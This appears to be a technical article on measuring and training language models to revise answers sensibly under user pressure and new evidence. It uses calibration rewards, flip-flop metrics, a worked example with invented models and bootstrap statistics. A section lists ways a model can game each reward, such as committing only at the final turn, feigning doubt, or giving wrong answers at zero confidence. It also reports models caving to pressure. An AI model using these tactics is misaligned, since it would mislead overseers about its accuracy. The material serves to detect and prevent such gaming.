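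With balanced training, the model kept its original accuracy and no longer lost accuracy when challenged, but it still adopted more than a fifth of the false claims. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether the model switched answers depended mainly on how plausible each answer was to the model, not on how confident the other speaker sounded.

The length of a model's replies may determine whether it can learn both to resist pressure and to correct its mistakes. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, giving in to pressure and correcting a mistake behave like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing either suppresses the other. With full-length replies, they behave like separate tendencies. Training a model not to give in on one-word answers is therefore likely to produce a model that never changes its answer.

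### Training models to state honest probabilities

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state both an answer and its confidence q that the answer was right, then subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

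On a test where the researchers had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, a model trained this way got 62.1% of questions right, compared with 63.0% for one trained only on correctness. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training and 0.40 for the untrained model, so correctness-only training made calibration worse.

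The weight on the penalty matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions on a similar test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The second column below gives the expected reward for honest confidence, and the others give accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Expected reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
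|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| −Brier alone | p² − p | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, a model does best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns a perfect 0. The double penalty makes that strategy worthwhile on any question where the model's chance of being right is below 50%, which explains why accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained with such rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so one good test result doesn't show that a flawed reward is safe.

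This problem arises only when the model chooses the answer whose probability it rates. If at every turn it must give the probability that a particular bill becomes law, it can't switch to an easier claim, so the plain Brier score is safe to use.

These studies reward one answer per question, but calibration can break down during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured calibration at each turn, using word probabilities as confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points after a persuasive message. They then trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity at every turn, which reduced the second-turn gap to 2.3 points. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200. The network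 therefore mainly corrected the average confidence and did less to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A natural adaptation of Damani and colleagues' reward is to apply it at every turn. This gives the model a reason to lower its confidence whenever it gives in to an argument it doubts, whereas a reward applied only at the final turn can't do this for earlier turns.

### Training on the updates themselves

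A more direct approach is to reward each update. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains a model that keeps a written list of beliefs during a long task, each with a level of certainty. One part of the reward depends on whether the change in beliefs follows logically from the latest observation, and another on whether the beliefs match the state of the environment. Using both makes sense because a model that starts with a false belief can update it logically and still end up with a false belief.

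If a simulation generates the evidence, the developer can also calculate the correct Bayesian probability and train the model to match it. In principle, the ordinary Brier score rewards the same answer, because the Bayesian probability gives the best expected score, but matching the probability directly is less noisy. When the Bayesian probability is 70%, a model that says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49 depending on the outcome, but its distance from the Bayesian probability is always zero. The model may learn the simulation's simple rules about evidence and not apply them to ordinary messages, where nobody states how reliable a source is. Testing it on real questions with known outcomes would show whether the skill transfers.

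### How a model can game each reward

For each reward, the table lists the easiest way to earn it without updating well and a check that would expose this. Most of the pairings are adaptations.

| Reward | Easiest way to game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Final-turn score | Wait to commit until the last turn | End some conversations early, without warning |
| Average Brier score | Feign doubt to obtain more evidence | Use a fixed script of user messages |
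| Improvement payments | Start with a bad answer | Compare first answers with the untrained model's |
| Improvement payments that ignore falls | Lower the answer, then raise it | Add up the payments with the falls included |
| Low flip rate | Never change | Measure how often wrong answers become right |
| Stability penalty | Stay near 50%, or move too little | Compare the Brier score with 0.25, and test with strong evidence |
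| Brier score of a chosen answer | Give a wrong answer with zero confidence | Measure accuracy on hard questions |

A developer can end conversations early to compute a reward as well as to check the model. If the developer scores one turn picked at random, the expected score equals the average over all turns, and a model that waits to commit scores lower whenever an early turn is picked.

Testers need cases where a model should change its answer to detect one that never does. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) asks each question alone, with user pressure, with a passage that supports a different answer, and with both the pressure and the passage. It counts adopting the user's unsupported answer as sycophancy and keeping the original answer against the passage as stubbornness. A model that never changes its answer has no sycophancy and maximum stubbornness. But the test uses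 only questions that the model first answered correctly, so testers need a second set of questions to measure whether the model corrects its own mistakes.

A model's total reward can rise while its accuracy on separate questions falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes this happening in a run whose reward added points for desirable behaviour to points for correctness. Changing the relative weight of the two only moved the problem elsewhere, so the guide recommends rewarding the behaviour only when the answer is correct.

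That rule would reduce the harm from a bonus for steadiness but not eliminate it. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, a right answer earns 1 point, and keeping the previous answer earns an extra 0.5. If the model gets the bonus whether or not the kept answer is right, it should switch only when the new answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. If it gets the bonus only when the kept answer is right, the threshold falls to 60%. An honest model would switch at 50%.

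### When to report consistency without rewarding it

When outcomes are available, there is no need to reward consistency separately, because the average Brier score already penalises pointless changes in probability. If a model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points to its probabilities, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.04 at every turn. Training on that score therefore discourages the noise. A further penalty on revisions would mainly reduce those that the evidence supports, making the model's reported probabilities less honest.

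A consistency reward is easiest to justify when questions have no outcome to score and are asked repeatedly with no new information between turns, because most revisions are then noise. Even then, a model could earn the full reward by sticking to any answer at all, and the reward would discourage it from correcting a mistake it noticed on rereading. To keep the answers accurate, a good part of the training needs to use questions whose outcomes can be scored.

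When switching plans burdens a user, the developer has a reason to penalise changes in a model's recommendations, but not in its probabilities. If a model both estimates the chance of rain and recommends either a picnic or a museum, the developer can penalise each change of recommendation and score the probability with the Brier score alone. The model can then keep recommending the museum while reporting that the chance of rain has fallen.

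*Beyond Accuracy* describes stability as primarily a tie-breaker between forecasts of similar accuracy, and a developer can use it this way to choose between two finished models. But choosing the most stable of fifty trained versions also rewards stability, and the chosen version may be the one that responds least to evidence. Developers who select models this way should first discard any version that falls short on evidence turns.

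## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

Three invented models each answer two yes-or-no questions over five turns, giving the probability of "yes" at every turn. Each question is whether a particular bill will become law. The first bill does, and the second fails. After the first answer, the user objects without giving a reason, then supplies a piece of evidence, then objects again and supplies more evidence. The user always objects to whichever answer the model currently considers more likely. The first piece of evidence favours the true answer by 3 to 1, and the second by 2 to 1.

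The reference rows start from the same first answer and update it by Bayes' rule. They ignore the objections because this script always objects, whatever the answer. On the first question, the odds of "yes" start at 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The first piece of evidence triples them to 4.5, and the second doubles them to 9, which is a probability of 0.90.

| Question and model | First answer | Pressure | Evidence | Pressure | Evidence | Flip-Flop Index | Average Brier score |
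|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true answer yes), reference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.079 |
| 1, stubborn | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 1, yielding | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.201 |
| 1, careful | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.091 |
| 2 (true answer no), reference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 2, stubborn | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.360 |
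| 2, yielding | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.174 |
| 2, careful | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.204 |

Ranking by the Flip-Flop Index alone would put the stubborn model first, even though that model did not respond to any of the evidence and still gave the failed bill a 60% chance at the end.

Scoring only the last answers would make the yielding model look almost as good as the careful one. The yielding model's final Brier scores average 0.043 and the careful model's average 0.031, compared with 0.260 for the stubborn model. But someone who acts whenever the probability is above 50% would have changed plans seven times with the yielding model and once with the careful one.

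A test with only the second question would rank the yielding model first, ahead of even the reference. Its first answer leaned towards "yes", which was wrong, so giving in to the first objection happened to improve its score. The second objection disputed a correct "no", and the model lost about two thirds of its lead over the reference in the last two turns.

Across both questions, the average Brier scores are 0.148 for the careful model, 0.188 for the yielding model and 0.260 for the stubborn one. The careful model would have a better average score than the yielding one in any mix where more than about 21% of the questions resembled the first.

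### Separating pressure from evidence

The next table averages the revisions over both questions. A revision after pressure counts as positive if the model moves away from the answer the user disputed, and a revision after evidence counts as positive if the model moves in the direction the evidence supports. Without this convention, the yielding model's three falls and one rise under pressure would partly cancel, giving an average of −0.125 instead of 0.325.

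| Model | Average revision after pressure | Average revision after evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.175 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 |
| Yielding | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Careful | 0.020 | 0.175 |

The careful model's average after evidence equals the reference's, but partly by coincidence, because the model moved too little after the stronger evidence and too much after the weaker. These errors are easier to see in odds. Dividing the odds after a message by the odds before it gives the strength of evidence that would justify the revision. This use of Bayes' rule is an adaptation.

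| Message | Correct strength | Yielding, questions 1 and 2 | Careful, questions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First objection | 1 | 2.8 and 2.8 | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| First evidence | 3 | 7.4 and 3.1 | 2.6 and 2.5 |
| Second objection | 1 | 6.0 and 6.9 | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| Second evidence | 2 | 8.5 and 3.7 | 2.3 and 2.2 |

The yielding model treated a bare objection as evidence of roughly 3 to 1 the first time and 6 or 7 to 1 the second. The values of 7.4 and 8.5 combine its response to the evidence with its recovery from the objection just before, so they don't show that it overvalues evidence. Its answers after the evidence on the first question, 0.80 and 0.85, are slightly below the reference. To measure its response to evidence alone, a tester would replay the conversation without the objections.

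The ratio of total movement to the total fall in uncertainty is 5.9 for the yielding model and 0.64 for the careful one. The right comparison is the reference's ratio of 0.62, not the Bayesian average of 1, because the script supplied only evidence that favoured the truth. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that the careful model underreacts.

### How uncertain the results are

Two questions can't establish which model is better. The yielding model's average Brier score is 0.110 worse than the careful model's on the first question and 0.030 better on the second, or 0.040 worse overall. To measure how much that figure depends on the choice of questions, the tester uses a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing two questions at random from the two available, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference. A quarter of the draws contain only the first question and give 0.110, a quarter contain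 only the second and give −0.030, and the rest give 0.040. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.030 to 0.110, which includes zero.

If the differences in a larger test had the same average and varied as much as these two, the test would need about 24 questions for the interval to exclude zero. With 200 questions, the interval would run from about 0.026 to 0.054. Two values are a very poor guide to the variation, though, so a tester should estimate it from a pilot test.

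Each draw must include the whole conversation for a question, and the same questions for every model. Otherwise, one draw might pair the yielding model's score on the first question (0.201) with the careful model's on the second (0.204) and make the two models look almost equal. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) follows this rule in a test with ten language versions of each conversation. It makes 10,000 draws and applies each one to all languages and conditions. Its intervals account for the choice of conversations but not for the randomness in the models' replies.

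Repeating each conversation lets you include that randomness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) ran 103 test instructions ten times each. Its bootstrap draws instructions, then draws from the ten runs of each. Ten runs of one question still count as one question, so repeats can't replace a varied set of questions.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, which warns against treating turns as independent, examined 65 correlations that looked significant when it pooled the turns of 202 conversations. When it resampled whole conversations instead, 30 were no longer significant. One user supplied 79% of the turns, so the share that lost significance may not apply elsewhere. On three public sets of human dialogue, it was between 0% and 5.3%. Resampling this way can still change the margins of error when it changes few conclusions. In a set of counselling dialogues, resampling whole recordings instead of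 single utterances widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.7.

The same reasoning applies to groups larger than a conversation. If twenty questions are about one news story, the tester should resample stories, because a model that misunderstands the story may get all twenty wrong.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there is no effect, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* calls such results "unresolved". It also points out that 21 identical samples are compatible with a model that gives the other answer up to 13% of the time.

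### What to report from a real test

A report should start with the number of questions, the number of runs of each, the number of turns, and the share of first answers that were right. The number of turns matters because the index depends on it. Griffiths and colleagues, for example, calculated an index of 13° from the first three forecasts of the wind direction at Melbourne Airport on 27 December 2020, and 6.4° from all seven.

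The report should also count unusable replies and show how much they could change the result. Suppose 10 of 200 conversations contain a refusal, and 38 of the other 190 have an index above 0.10. That is 20% of the usable conversations, but the true figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 19% to 24%. When comparing two models, the tester should drop a conversation for both if either has a missing answer. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes the same practice at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The bureau also plots the difference between two systems with a 95% interval, separately for each lead day. For conversations, the equivalent is a separate result for each turn.

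The main results should then include:

- the average Flip-Flop Index and net change, with intervals
- the share of conversations with an index above values chosen in advance, such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30
- the average Brier score over all turns and at the last turn
- the average revision after pressure and after evidence, beside the reference and the control conversations
- the same results split by whether the first answer was right

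Both of the yielding model's conversations exceed 0.20, and one exceeds 0.30, while the careful model's don't exceed 0.05. Sampling noise alone can produce values below 0.05, so they mean little. Griffiths and colleagues plot the share of values above a chosen threshold on the same graph as the skill score, so that readers don't mistake steadiness for accuracy.

For answers without probabilities, the report should give separate rates for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. Results for real models show how much the type of turn matters. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models by suggesting a wrong answer after right answers and giving evidence after wrong ones. The evidence was either a reference note or the same text introduced with "I think". The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

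| Model | Right answers abandoned after pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same text as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The models that gave in most to pressure also corrected the most mistakes. Qwen3 looks by far the best overall, because it abandoned far fewer right answers and corrected only slightly fewer wrong ones. But the test included no misleading notes, so it can't show whether a model would accept whatever it was told.

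The averages also hide large differences between question sets. Gemma abandoned 20.0% of its right answers on mathematics problems and 96.4% on fact-checking. A report that covers several subjects should give the result for each.

### Software for the calculations

Testers don't have to program the main measures themselves, because the scores library includes both the Flip-Flop Index and the Brier score. Leeuwenburg, Loveday and colleagues (2024) explain in *scores* that the open-source package developed from the Bureau of Meteorology's own system. According to scores' *Release Notes (What's New)* (2026), version 2.6.0 came out on 17 July 2026, and the package now contains more than 75 metrics and tools.

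One of its functions calculates the index for each series, and another gives the share of series above chosen values. To use them for conversations, the tester enters turn numbers in place of a forecaster's lead days.

The package also has a bootstrap function. The scores tutorial *Block bootstrapping technique* uses it to resample blocks of neighbouring days and places while leaving the lead days intact. The equivalent for conversations is to resample questions and keep each question's turns together. Testers have to calculate the average revisions after pressure and after evidence themselves, but this takes only subtraction and the labels from the script.

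### Warning signs

An unusual result can come from the model, the script or the analysis. The table lists likely causes and how to check for each one.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The index is near zero, and evidence has little effect | The model is sticking to its visible earlier answer | Give all the evidence in one message |
| The model changes its answer after pressure and changes back after evidence | It gives in to objections | Replay the conversation without the objections |
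| The answers swing just as much without pressure | Sampling noise, or an unusual first answer | Sample the first question many times |
| Every model jumps at the same turn | The message changed the question | Compare the wording of each turn |
| The answer changes after the user rejects a proposal | The model is following the wrong requirement | Ask which requirement now applies, in a copy of the conversation |
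| Revisions after evidence go the right way but are too small | Caution, or distrust of the source | Present the same text as a reference note |
| Pressure moves answers towards "no" on every question | A bias towards the word "no" | Reverse the wording of the question |
| Sound and false evidence have the same effect | The model accepts any plausible argument | Compare both on the same questions |
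| Pressure and evidence both have less effect after training | The model has learned not to change its answers | Test it on wrong first answers with sound evidence |
| Two models differ by a similar amount at every turn | They interpret the question differently | Ask each to restate the question |
| The intervals are very narrow despite few conversations | The analysis treats turns as independent | Resample whole conversations |

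It is hard to tell from the numbers alone why a model revises too little. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), human annotators found most of the models' belief changes reasonable. They attributed the inconsistencies mostly to different starting beliefs, cautious updating and limited use of new evidence. These are impressions from reading the conversations, so they suggest causes to test but don't establish them. The results of Ma and colleagues support distrust of the source as one cause, since all four models corrected fewer mistakes when the note appeared as the user's claim.

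Ma and colleagues also found a case in which training reduced both kinds of revision. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure, the share of right answers it abandoned on fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after being given a reference note fell by 53.7 points. Reporting only the first figure would have made the training look like an improvement.

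A model can also do well at the first pressure turn and badly afterwards. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) followed four models from a first challenge to a counter-argument. Nemotron 3 Super 120B gave in least often at the first challenge (23.6%) but had the weakest recovery afterwards, and its answers got worse in 31.6% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recovered in about half of cases. Averaging the two pressure turns would hide this difference.

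A steady gap between two sets of forecasts may mean they are predicting different things, as the Bureau of Meteorology found with its wind forecasts. The automated system predicted the typical wind at a given time, while meteorologists predicted something closer to the strongest sustained wind within the hour. According to Loveday and colleagues, the comparison led the bureau to define two forecasts, one for each quantity.
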